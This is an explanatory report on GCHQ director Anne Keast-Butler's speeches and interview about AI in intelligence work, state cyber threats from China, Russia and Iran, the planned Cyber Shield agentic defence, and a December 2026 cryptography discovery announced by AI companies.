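# Anne Keast-Butler on AI, intelligence work and rivalry between states

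## Who is Anne Keast-Butler, and where has she spoken about AI?

Anne Keast-Butler has been the director of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications and defends the country's computer networks against attack, since 2023. Since 2024 she has talked in public about how her staff use artificial intelligence (AI), how hostile states and criminals use it, and why British companies should hurry to protect themselves. Nearly everything of substance she has said publicly about AI is in two full speeches and one reported interview.

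### What GCHQ does

GCHQ, short for Government Communications Headquarters, dates from 1919. Its oldest job is signals intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. During the Second World War, its codebreakers at Bletchley Park used the Bombe and Colossus machines against enemy ciphers. Today it has sites in Cheltenham, Manchester and London.

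GCHQ works alongside two better-known agencies. AM 920 The Answer's *UK cyberspying chief calls AI 'an unstoppable force' and warns about Russia* identifies them as MI5, the domestic security service, and MI6, the foreign intelligence agency. MI5 investigates threats such as terrorism and espionage inside the United Kingdom, while MI6 gathers intelligence abroad, largely from human sources. GCHQ gathers intelligence from communications and data, and shares what it learns with both.

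GCHQ makes codes as well as breaking them. In her 2026 lecture, Keast-Butler credited the agency's work in the 1970s with pioneering public key cryptography, the mathematics that now protects online shopping. She added that cryptography secures Britain's fighter jets and nuclear deterrent. The full text of the lecture is in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026).

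The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ set up in 2016, does most of the defensive work. It advises companies, public bodies and private citizens on cyber security and helps deal with the most serious attacks. In her foreword to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024), Keast-Butler mentions a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the health service, which disrupted thousands of procedures and appointments across six NHS trusts. (Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays.) The NCSC was working on AI before she first gave a speech about it. It published guidelines for building AI systems securely in November 2023, and in January 2024 it assessed how AI would change the cyber threat over the next two years.

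Britain set up the National Cyber Force in 2020 to bring its offensive cyber capabilities under one command. Martin (2026), in *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force*, describes it as a partnership between the defence and intelligence communities. Its first commander, James Babbage, had spent nearly 30 years at GCHQ, and his successor, Air Vice-Marshal Tim Neal-Hopes, came from the armed forces. A third commander took over in September 2026, but the government did not immediately release the name. Keast-Butler said in her lecture that the force mounts operations "every single day" against hostile states, terrorists, child sex offenders and other criminals, but she did not describe any of the operations.

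GCHQ's director is responsible for people who listen in on foreign networks, break into them, or secure British ones. In her 2024 foreword, Keast-Butler presents this as an advantage, because the agency's intelligence informs the NCSC's defensive work and the defensive work informs the intelligence. It also makes some of her remarks on AI unclear, because she rarely specifies which of these people she means when she says that "we" use it.

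### UKUSA and Five Eyes

GCHQ's closest partner is the National Security Agency (NSA), its American counterpart. The relationship began in 1941, when Alastair Denniston, GCHQ's first director, shared British codebreaking secrets with a visiting American team at Bletchley Park. In 1946 the two countries formalised their cooperation in the UKUSA agreement, under which they share signals intelligence. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined later, and the alliance became known as Five Eyes. IET's *GCHQ unveils AI cyber security system as UK enters moment of consequence* and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *The U.K.’s top spy says the window to stay ahead of China* (2026) both trace the alliance to that agreement. Keast-Butler said in the lecture that British and American codebreakers still work side by side in GCHQ's offices and in NSA offices from Fort Meade to San Antonio.

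The five countries also issue public warnings together. On 23 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies published a joint call to action, which New Zealand's NCSC announced in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026). It was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and how quickly and at what scale these models can find and exploit software weaknesses.

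### Her career

Keast-Butler calls herself a mathematician and has spent about three decades in national security, much of that time at MI5. *Ms Anne Keast-Butler*, a page from Merton College, Oxford, where she is an honorary fellow, outlines her career. She held several operational posts at MI5 and worked for a time in Whitehall, where she helped to launch the National Cyber Security Programme. She also spent two years on loan to GCHQ, where she ran its work against terrorism and serious organised crime. Back at MI5, she became director general for strategy and then deputy director general, in charge of all operational, investigative and protective security work. That job included MI5's response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

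GCHQ (2023) announced on 11 April 2023 that the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, had chosen Anne Keast-Butler as its next director with the prime minister's agreement. She succeeded Sir Jeremy Fleming that May, becoming the 17th director and the first woman in the post. She was still director on 2 December 2026, when Martin (2026) quoted her in that role in *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow*.

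None of these jobs was in AI research. In her remarks on AI, she discusses how it can help or harm an intelligence agency, and rarely how the systems work internally.

### What she has said in public, by date

On 14 May 2024, Keast-Butler gave the keynote in Birmingham at CYBERUK, the government's main cyber security conference. More than 2,000 people attended, including security professionals and foreign delegations. The next speakers were the US national cyber director and a senior security executive from Google. The NCSC published the full text and listed its intended readers as businesses, public bodies and cyber security professionals. Keast-Butler (2024), in *CYBERUK 2024*, said that GCHQ wanted to build security into AI, understand how adversaries use it and use it to improve its own work. The speech was mostly about Russia, Iran, China and the resilience of British organisations,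 with about 200 words on AI.

In her foreword to the NCSC's annual review in late 2024, Keast-Butler mentioned AI and quantum computing together. She made the general point that new technologies improve people's lives and also help attackers.

In April 2025, Keast-Butler made two appearances at the RSA Conference, a large security industry gathering in San Francisco, but there is little to quote from either. On 30 April she talked on stage with Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director. Friedman (2025), in *UK cyber leader argues for secure by design adoption*, reports that she argued for continued government work on "secure by design", the principle that makers should build security into a product from the start. That week she also joined a roundtable on AI security held by the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a British public-private partnership. Plexal's *Director GCHQ joins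 LASR roundtable on resilience and commercial potential* (2025), an account by one of the partners, lists conclusions such as the slow uptake of AI security products, but attributes none of them to her. The roundtable was held behind closed doors, according to GCSCC's *Cyber Leaders Convene at RSA for Roundtable on AI Security*, a notice from an Oxford University research centre involved in the event.

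On 22 October 2025, Christopher Ahlberg interviewed Keast-Butler on stage at Predict Europe, a cyber security conference in London. Ahlberg co-founded Recorded Future, the company that organised the conference. The fullest account is The Record's *UK facing ‘most contested and complex’ threat in decades, warns GCHQ director* (2025). Keast-Butler said that staff at all three agencies had large language models (AI systems that are trained on vast amounts of text and can write, translate and summarise). She also asked where a human must stay in the loop, approving a decision before a system acts on it.

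Recorded Future also owns The Record, according to a disclosure in the article, so one company ran the event, asked the questions and selected the quotations. But Keast-Butler was answering questions aloud in the interview, and her sentences are looser and more candid than anything in her prepared speeches.

On 27 May 2026, Keast-Butler gave the first GCHQ Annual Lecture at Bletchley Park, to an invited audience that included technology companies and researchers. She said that frontier AI was exposing weak points in technology that society relies on, that GCHQ was embedding it deeper in its operations, and that the agency had drawn up a blueprint for a national cyber defence using agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The lecture is her longest treatment of AI. *GCHQ on cyber, AI* (Rowe, 2026) gives the address of the as-delivered text on GCHQ's website.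 Brian Sims writes in the trade magazine *Security Matters* that the annual lecture is meant to set out the agency's assessment of the threats.

**June 2026, London.** London Tech Week's *Anne Keast-Butler* lists her as a speaker at the technology conference but gives only a short biography. The 2026 event took place about two weeks after the lecture, and Liz Kendall spoke there as technology secretary on 9 June (*Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*). Without a text or report of Keast-Butler's remarks, the listing is not evidence of her views on AI.

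The wording of the two speeches is dependable. Versions differ slightly, but none of the differences noted here changes the meaning. In the official text of the 2024 speech, she calls Birmingham "a hub for future tech in the UK", while a transcript from the audio, Keast-Butler (2024), has "a UK hub for future tech". Press quotations from the 2026 lecture also differ by a word in places. The as-delivered text has a narrowing window for "the UK and our allies", and Quiroz-Gutierrez's version omits "our". Reporters may have worked from an advance copy.

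### How to read a speech by a spy chief

Keast-Butler remarked at Bletchley Park that heads of intelligence agencies rarely speak in public. When they do, they express government policy as well as their own opinions. In her 2024 keynote, she quoted the prime minister's warning from the day before that the coming years would be among "the most dangerous and transformational", and cited a line the foreign secretary had used at the NCSC's headquarters the previous week. In 2026 she urged businesses to prepare for quantum computers that could break today's encryption. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats* notes that this repeated an existing NCSC call.

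The heads of MI5 and MI6 have given similar warnings. Keast-Butler told her audience in 2026 that she and her two counterparts pool their insights and "see the world in similar ways". *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (Ronald and Paton Walsh, 2026) reported that the head of MI5 spoke in October 2026 of a "more contested era". Keast-Butler also used the word "contested", both in the 2025 interview and in the lecture. In December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, warned of "broad, complex cyber disruption ahead" and asked for an international agreement, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026). Because the agencies share their intelligence, these warnings are not three independent findings.

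Much of the evidence behind such speeches is classified. In the lecture Keast-Butler said that "new intelligence" put the number of Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine at almost half a million, but she gave neither a source nor a method. She also said that frontier AI was finding faults in widely used technology, but did not name a model, a fault or a victim. Outsiders can test a claim like that against published research, but they have much less evidence for checking what she says about GCHQ's own plans and tools. The Stack's *GCHQ teases blueprint for agentic AI national cyber defense* noted how few details she gave of the blueprint, and GCHQ had not answered The Stack's questions by publication.

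Keast-Butler also uses her speeches to urge people to act. She was open about this in October 2025, after attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods had put cyber security in the news. She said the public attention was "a really good opportunity to land a message", and confirmed that GCHQ and the government had written to hundreds of chief executives. In 2026 she called for cyber security to become "ten times more urgent" and asked the technology companies in the room to work with GCHQ if they were not already doing so. This purpose gives her good reason to dwell on danger, but in the interview she also volunteered that defenders stop far more attacks than the public hears about.

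Keast-Butler's audience also includes allied governments. She praised the UKUSA partnership as "fundamental" to both countries' security when, as AM 920 The Answer reported, President Donald Trump's "America First" policy was straining relations between London and Washington.

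## How does she say AI changes intelligence work?

Keast-Butler describes AI mainly as a way to handle large amounts of data. GCHQ collects far more than its analysts can read, so most of the selection happens before a person sees any of it. In the 2026 lecture that ThePrint published, she said the agency exploits "ever greater volumes, velocity and variety of data" and that AI can draw new value from it at ever faster speeds. She did not explain how, but a 2020 study that GCHQ commissioned and GCHQ's own 2021 paper on AI ethics give more detail.

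### More data than analysts can read

Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, called information overload perhaps the greatest technical challenge for Britain's national security community. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, and relied largely on confidential interviews, so readers cannot trace many of their findings to a source. But they based their account of how GCHQ intercepts communications in bulk on a published 2016 review by Lord Anderson, a former independent reviewer of terrorism legislation.

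GCHQ first chooses which bearers to intercept. A bearer is a channel that carries many people's traffic, for example inside a fibre-optic cable. Automatic filters then throw away the traffic least likely to be useful. GCHQ searches what remains, sometimes for a single target and sometimes by combining several criteria. Even these searches return too much, so analysts use their experience to decide which results to open. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the independent body that authorises and inspects the use of surveillance powers, said in its 2018 report that it was confident analysts do not review most of the data collected in bulk.

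Much of this process was therefore automatic before GCHQ had language models. AI can improve the existing filters and take on work that only people used to do.

### Where AI can enter

A machine-learning filter can be trained on items that analysts have already labelled as useful or useless, then used to score new ones. Babuta and colleagues thought AI could also find connections between separate bulk datasets more efficiently than people can.

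An intercepted phone call in a foreign language is hard to search until software or a linguist turns it into text. Automatic transcription and translation do that quickly. Speaker identification lets an analyst look for one voice across many recordings.

The next job is to work out who is talking to whom. GCHQ's 2021 ethics paper, *Pioneering a New National Security*, gives examples of how AI could help. It could map a trafficking network by connecting people, accounts and transactions. It could "follow the money" through long chains of online payments, possibly as far as a state sponsor or a terrorist group. It could combine images, messages and sensor readings to predict where an illegal cargo will arrive. Child sex offenders often use several accounts under false identities, and AI could help to link these to one person. It could also search chat room text for signs of grooming, and spare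 analysts from looking at some of the most disturbing images.

Anomaly detection software learns what normal activity on a network looks like and flags departures from it, so it doesn't need a description of what it is looking for. It can reveal malicious software that nobody has catalogued, which an antivirus program working from a list of known threats would miss. In the October 2025 interview that The Record reported, Keast-Butler said she expected a net benefit from AI because computers can spot anomalies that "the human eye will miss". But unusual activity is often harmless, such as the surge of traffic when a company moves its files to a new supplier.

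GCHQ also saw a use for AI against foreign disinformation. AI could detect faked video, block networks of automated accounts and help find the organisations behind them, so that online operations could counter those organisations.

Summarising has probably changed most since those documents came out. In 2020 Babuta and colleagues described software that picks out key frames from a long video to show an analyst what has changed. As an example of rapid progress in language, they cited GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could write coherent paragraphs. Large language models can now summarise a thick file of translated messages in seconds, although an analyst who relies on the summary still has to check the originals for anything important.

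That leaves judgement about what a message means, whether its sender is dangerous, and what to do about it. Babuta and colleagues found no use of AI that could replace this judgement. They especially doubted that AI could predict what an individual will do, since terrorist violence is rare and past attackers differ widely in background and motive. In 2021 GCHQ wrote that AI was "not yet sophisticated enough" to make independent decisions about people, and committed itself to "augmented intelligence", in which software highlights information and an analyst decides. Models have improved greatly since then, so the general conclusion that AI can't replace human judgement needs revisiting. The shortage of past attacks to learn from is harder to overcome with better models.

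GCHQ used the word "could" in almost all of its 2021 examples, so they are good evidence of what the agency wanted to use AI for, but not of what it was already using AI for at the time.

### An invented example of triage

A good filter still needs people to check what it flags, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose GCHQ holds 10 million messages, of which 100 are relevant to an investigation. A filter catches 99% of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

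| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevant | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Irrelevant | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 100,098 | 9,899,902 | 10,000,000 |

About one in 1,000 of the flagged messages is relevant, compared with one in 100,000 before filtering. If an analyst can read 500 messages a day, the full collection would take 20,000 working days, which is more than anyone could do. The flagged messages would take about 200, so a small team could read them in a couple of months.

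Yet about 99.9% of the flagged messages are irrelevant. An agency that investigated every sender would be wrong roughly a thousand times for each time it was right. Relevant messages are so rare that even a small error rate on the others produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one irrelevant message in 100,000, and making it that strict usually makes it miss more of the relevant ones.

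A second filter can help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, it would leave about 98 relevant messages and 1,000 irrelevant ones. In practice, two filters trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Checking the flagged messages also can't recover the one relevant message that the first filter discarded. Someone has to read a sample of the discarded messages to estimate how often that happens.

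Keast-Butler has not given error rates for GCHQ's tools in her speeches or the reported interview, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

### From "exploring" AI to everyday use

Keast-Butler set out three aims in May 2024. The first was to help developers build security and safety into AI, the second was to understand how adversaries use it, and the third was to explore how it could improve GCHQ's own capabilities. According to The Record, she again described three priorities in October 2025, which were to raise productivity and free analysts for higher-value work, to put "secure by design" principles into new AI systems, and to understand how adversaries exploit the technology.

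Both lists cover the same three interests. The biggest change is in how she described GCHQ's own use of AI, which came last in 2024 and first in 2025. In 2024 she spoke of "exploring" it, but by 2025 there was a practical aim about staff time. The 2024 list also mentioned both safety and security, while the 2025 list mentioned only security. That could matter, since a system can be well protected against hackers and still behave dangerously. However, the 2025 list is a reporter's paraphrase and may have lost a word or changed the order.

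The contrast is also weaker than it looks, because straight after saying in 2024 that GCHQ was exploring AI, she said it was using AI "across all parts of the intelligence and security cycle". Both statements can be true if the agency had long used older machine learning and was still trying out generative models, which produce text or images, but she didn't draw that distinction.

By October 2025, she had disclosed that staff at GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 could use large language models. This is the most concrete thing she has said about everyday use, but she did not name the models or say how many people had them. Access to a model could mean using it to draft emails or to search intercepted messages, which are very different uses.

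In the same interview she called automation "really key". She asked where "you absolutely have to have a human in the loop" and where it was possible to remove people from it, but left the question open. She was speaking at a cyber security conference, so she may have been thinking more of network defence than of decisions about suspects. GCHQ had already treated defence as a special case in 2021, when it wrote that few analysts would want a firewall to wait for someone to confirm its decision.

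In her 2026 lecture, Keast-Butler said GCHQ was embedding frontier AI "deeper into our operations" to improve algorithms, translate foreign languages and "find needles in haystacks". The 2020 study had already described the last two uses, as translation and triage. Improving algorithms is newer and vaguer. She gave no example, so it might mean that a model helps GCHQ's programmers write faster search software, or that it helps mathematicians with codebreaking. "Deeper" implies that GCHQ was already using frontier models in operations by then, not just for office work.

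### The plan for agentic cyber defence

The lecture's main announcement was the blueprint for a national capability that would "hardwire cutting-edge agentic AI into machine speed cyber defence". "Machine speed" means the AI agents would respond without waiting for a person at each step.

CyberScoop's *UK spy chief labels AI ‘unstoppable force’* said GCHQ had spent months developing defensive capabilities, but Keast-Butler herself claimed only a blueprint. Infosecurity Magazine reported briefing details in which AI agents detect and flag threats to critical national infrastructure and airlines. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* added a target date, which she had not mentioned on stage.

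In early July, the NCSC and the government's science department announced the project as Cyber Shield. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) summarised an update by Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses in a network, as human security testers do when they attack a client's network with permission, and "blue" agents would defend it. Both would work within limits set by the network's owner, the government or a regulator.

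A red agent at a water company might, for example, find a flaw in the software that controls the pumps. A blue agent would close off the vulnerable part or repair it, then share the details so that agents at other companies could check for the same flaw. The NCSC wants these agents to be reliable, able to explain what they do, and able to cooperate securely across organisations. It also wants automatic scans of important British networks and the power to take some measures nationally, such as blocking a malicious web domain.

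The July plan went beyond flagging threats. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes a progression from finding vulnerabilities to repairing them automatically. Her question about humans in the loop becomes pressing once repairs are automatic. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but an unnecessary repair could stop a pump, and a wrongly blocked domain could cut the whole country off from a legitimate service.

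Only part of the planned Cyber Shield exists. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the NCSC already does some automated scanning, but fully autonomous repair still needs significant progress in research. The NCSC intends to start with network defenders in government and critical sectors, but gave no timetable in July. Later that year, *Cyber Shield* (2026), part of the NCSC's annual review, called the project "the UK's programme to build agentic detection, analysis and response".

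Security companies welcomed the idea but doubted it could be delivered. Michael Adjej of Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would keep most organisations from working at machine speed. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked who would deal with everything the scanners found. Both work for firms that sell security products, but their objections are practical. A critic in CPO Magazine said that an agent cannot fix a system "you don't know exists", and cited the National Audit Office's finding that nearly a third of government IT is outdated.

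In September 2026 Dave Chismon described a related difficulty in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, arguing that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. He quoted a security researcher's maxim that attack poses technical problems and defence poses political ones. An attacker needs one method that works, but a defender who has a working repair may still need permission to switch off a hospital's server to install it. Faster agents help much less with getting permission than with solving technical problems.

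### Partnerships with AI labs

GCHQ will rely on others to build some of this technology. In the lecture, Keast-Butler mentioned "our new partnerships with frontier AI labs" as part of an effort to bring new technology into the intelligence agencies and to use GCHQ's security expertise to strengthen commercial products.

She named no lab. Other parts of government have published agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but neither establishes that the company is one of GCHQ's partners. Cyprus Mail's *UK and OpenAI sign strategic deal to boost AI security and research* (2025) reported that OpenAI and the government would explore uses of AI in areas including defence and security. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, which the science department made, provides for technical exchanges with the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies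 advanced models.

Her remarks on sovereignty help explain why GCHQ would want such partners. She said the days of state-owned supercomputers like Colossus were "long gone", and that sovereign technology need not be British-made as long as the country manages its suppliers, dependencies and data carefully. By that standard, Cyber Shield, which the NCSC calls "sovereign", could run on an American company's model. Whether it would remain under British control depends on terms she did not describe, such as where the model runs and whether the company can see GCHQ's data or withdraw the service.

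## What dangers does she see from rival states and from AI itself?

Keast-Butler treats China as GCHQ's biggest long-term problem and Russia and Iran as more immediate threats. She discusses AI in all three cases as one of several technologies, along with satellites, quantum computers and large stores of data. She says less about the dangers of AI itself, and most of those she mentions come from what people might do with it.

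### China

In her 2024 keynote, Keast-Butler called China "the epoch-defining challenge" and said GCHQ devoted more resources to it than to any other single mission. She accused Beijing of making the internet less secure for everyone, with help from a growing market of hacking firms and data brokers. She also said China wanted to shape global technology standards in its favour and to assert its dominance within 10 to 15 years.

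Standards are the technical rules that let equipment from different makers work together, such as those for how a phone connects to a mast. A country whose engineers write them can favour its own companies' designs, and everyone else may have to use those designs for decades. She did not say which standards she meant, or whether they included any for AI.

Although China took up most of GCHQ's effort, Keast-Butler said in the same speech that Britain wanted to engage with it where both would benefit, on issues such as climate change, safe trade and AI safety. She said it mattered that China had signed the declaration on AI at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

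Christopher Ahlberg interviewed Keast-Butler in October 2025, when Chinese espionage was in the news because the trial of two parliamentary workers suspected of selling information to Beijing had collapsed. According to The Record, she said the challenge was not new, but that more of British life now depended on the internet and data. She also said that GCHQ and its foreign partners had named three Chinese companies that August for their part in breaking into critical systems.

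By May 2026 she was calling China "a tech superpower" with sophisticated cyber, intelligence and military capabilities, and she no longer offered to engage with it or suggested working with it on anything. She was speaking at Bletchley Park and mentioned the 2023 summit held there, but not China's signature. The omission doesn't prove that policy had changed, since she also left out technology standards and GCHQ's division of resources. Still, the summit gave her an obvious opening to repeat the offer.

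Some outside evidence supports the "superpower" description. The Record's *Russia conducting daily attacks on UK 'from seabed to cyberspace'*, a report from the lecture, noted that Dutch military intelligence had judged a month earlier that China was level with the United States in offensive cyber capabilities. The outlet had also reviewed documents about a Chinese system for developing AI to attack the critical infrastructure of neighbouring countries. This evidence is about hacking and doesn't show how China's AI compares with the West's more generally.

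### Russia and Iran

Russia gets more attention than China in the 2026 lecture. Keast-Butler described Russia's hybrid activity (hostile acts short of open war) as daily, and mentioned threats to undersea cables and pipelines, the smuggling of Western technology, sabotage and attempted assassinations. The month before, Britain had disclosed that it had tracked a Russian submarine operation near seabed infrastructure and forced it to retreat. In 2024, Keast-Butler had said that Russia used to create the right conditions for hacking groups but was now "nurturing and inspiring" them, and in some cases seemed to be coordinating physical attacks on the West.

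AI has almost no part in this account. She did not say that Russia was using it for any of these activities.

She spent less time on Iran. In 2024 she called it aggressive in cyberspace and warned against underestimating it just because it did not always use the most advanced tools. In 2026 she cited reports that satellite imagery had supported Iranian attacks in the Gulf.

Her descriptions of how well these states work together have varied. In 2024 she spoke of Putin's growing reliance on China, North Korea and Iran, and in 2025 she listed "states cooperating with each other" among the sources of cyber attacks. In 2026 she said that intelligence showed partnerships "plagued with distrust", and that "our adversaries don't do teamwork". These statements are compatible, since governments that distrust each other can still trade drones for money. But she made the 2026 remarks while praising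 Britain's alliances, and anyone who heard only those remarks would underestimate the cooperation she had warned about seven months earlier.

### The narrowing window

The lecture's central claim is that there is "a narrowing window for the UK and our allies to stay ahead" in technology and data. In the text that ThePrint published, she supports it with three developments. Armies in conflicts from Ukraine to Iran increasingly rely on data, AI and automation. Technology companies are releasing AI products at a remarkable pace, "as algorithms are weaponised often just below the threshold of traditional warfare". China has caught up enough to count as a superpower.

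The threshold matters because an attack below it does not clearly justify a military response, so a state can attack every day at little risk. Keast-Butler did not say who was weaponising algorithms or how, and her words allow two readings. Infosecurity Magazine took her to mean that people were turning newly released AI tools into weapons. The Record wrote of "the algorithms shaping public opinion", which sounds more like propaganda.

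She also did not say whom Britain had to stay ahead of. The headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article names China and Russia, but Keast-Butler named neither in that sentence, and she mentioned only China as a competitor in that part of the lecture. Her claim that the window is narrowing assumes that Britain and its allies are ahead now. She did not say how large their lead is or when they might lose it, so the claim is more useful as a call to act than as a forecast that anyone could check.

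Describing the threat as a contest between states also leaves out the criminals who did the most visible damage to Britain in 2025. In the Royal United Services Institute's *Times Radio with John Pienaar* (2025), a commentator from the institute said that the cyberattacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover were "definitely not" directed or tasked by the Russian state. The commentator argued that cybercrime was having the biggest impact on the country, ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

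Keast-Butler's remarks partly answer this objection. She began her 2024 keynote with ransomware, and in 2025 she still called it the most acute threat. Her point about Russia nurturing criminal groups also makes crime harder to separate from state action, although it does not show that Russia was behind these particular attacks. The balance may also depend on the target, with criminals causing more disruption in shops and factories and states doing more of the probing of power and water. The NCSC dealt with over 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and could link about 75% of them to hostile states, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure*.

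Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, gave a different reason to doubt that staying ahead is enough, though she was not replying to Keast-Butler. "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere," she said in December 2026, quoted in ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). If that is right, a country could stay ahead and still be harmed by a dangerous model, including one its own companies built. Competition also gives developers a reason to cut testing short.

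In the lecture, Keast-Butler said that no nation could face these threats alone, and that Britain must go "as fast as we can, but with our eyes wide open". She wanted security built into new technology from the start. This is a partial answer because the partners she named were the Five Eyes, European countries and NATO. Allies can defend themselves together, but they cannot limit what China builds without China's agreement. In her 2024 speech, she had left more room for seeking that agreement.

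### Technological sovereignty

Britain could be ahead of its rivals and still not be in control if it depends on technology from abroad. Keast-Butler addressed this by defining technological sovereignty as the "agency, ability and agility of nations to shape their own digital future". She rejected the stricter policy of keeping data in the country and shutting out foreign IT, saying only that it "doesn't work".

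Keast-Butler's test was "assured access to your data" and knowing whom you trust to keep the technology sound. She then turned immediately to the importance of British-designed encryption. An invented example shows what she may have meant. A hospital keeps its patient records in a data centre in Leeds, but a foreign company runs the software. If the company withdraws its service, the hospital loses access to its records even though they are still in England. A second hospital that keeps an encrypted copy abroad and holds the only key has more control over its data.

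This kind of control is harder to verify than where a product was made. A supplier may depend on other suppliers, and a contract that looks safe in peacetime may not hold in a crisis. She spoke of a world of "big tech dominance and pervasive Chinese technology", but did not explain how a buyer should weigh dependence on an American company against dependence on a Chinese one.

### The incident figures

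In October 2025 Keast-Butler said there had been "over four times as many attacks" in the year to September as in the year before, and that the NCSC was dealing with four significant incidents a week.

The NCSC's own figures show a smaller rise. techUK's *NCSC publishes Annual Review 2025* (2025) reported a record number of nationally significant incidents and a 50% increase in those the NCSC classed as highly significant. A summary on a forum run by the IT company Advania lists 1, 4, 12 and 18 highly significant incidents over four successive years. The increase from 12 to 18 is the 50% rise. The only fourfold rise, from 1 to 4, came two years earlier.

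We can also check the fourfold rise against her weekly figure. Four incidents a week is about 208 a year, so a fourfold rise would mean no more than 52 the year before. The NCSC's Annual Review 2024 counted 89 nationally significant incidents, which makes the increase about 2.3 times, still steep enough to worry about but well short of four.

She may have been counting something else, such as all attacks that GCHQ detected, or she may have mixed up "four a week" and "four times" while speaking without a script. The Record's article describes a quadrupling of "the most significant" attacks, but the NCSC's published rise in that category was only 50%. The NCSC's figures count the incidents it handled, and they can rise because more victims ask for help. Professional Security quoted Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, using the 50% figure, which is the safer one to repeat.

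### A "bumpy" path

Keast-Butler expected AI to help defenders overall, but told Ahlberg that progress would be "bumpy", with "some uneven bits where the bad guys get the upper hand". She said this was because attackers would use new tools in ways that GCHQ's "ethical approach" ruled out for its own staff.

Thirteen months later, the NCSC's annual review gave some support to the first half of this forecast. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency said AI was already beginning to reshape the threat. It thought AI was highly likely to let attackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

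Speed alone makes attacks more dangerous. If criminals can turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack in an hour, a company that installs security updates once a month is exposed for most of the month. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned in November that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place.

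Her explanation about ethics has less support. Where ordinary precautions would have stopped an attack, the main problem was that the victim hadn't taken them, and looser ethical rules at GCHQ would not have helped. After the lecture, Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware, similarly told businesses to close the gaps in their basic controls now. He was startled that the planned agentic cyber defence might take five years. He has products to sell, but NCSC's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) gives much the same advice, and says security fundamentals are the best way to repel many everyday attacks. Ethical limits could matter more in GCHQ's own intelligence gathering or offensive operations, where outsiders have no basis for comparison.

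### Encryption and the discovery of December 2026

In the May lecture, Keast-Butler said that working quantum computers would defeat codes that protect secrets today. As a mathematician, she said, she had always known practical quantum technology to be a decade away, "but that's changed". She urged businesses to follow the NCSC's timetable for moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

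Much of today's encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do but very slow to reverse. RSA, a widely used method, works because a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers but needs an impractical amount of time to recover them from the product. A large quantum computer could recover them quickly. An ordinary computer could too if someone found a good enough mathematical shortcut, and AI has become very good at mathematics.

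On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use", and that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the NSA's guidance was to remove several widely used algorithms, but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them.

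Two days earlier Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, and many people assumed the warning was about this. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that it was not. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the discovery was new and valid and concerned "other algorithms" in current use. He saw no immediate threat, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said people should not worry about their bank accounts. About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

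Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had made it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies will not publish their methods.

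Keeping the method secret makes sense, since publishing it could help an attacker before anyone had replaced the weak algorithms. But a hospital or bank that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't decide which of its systems to replace first. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian complained that the experts who knew the details had sworn to keep them secret, which left everyone else to work from "breadcrumbs".

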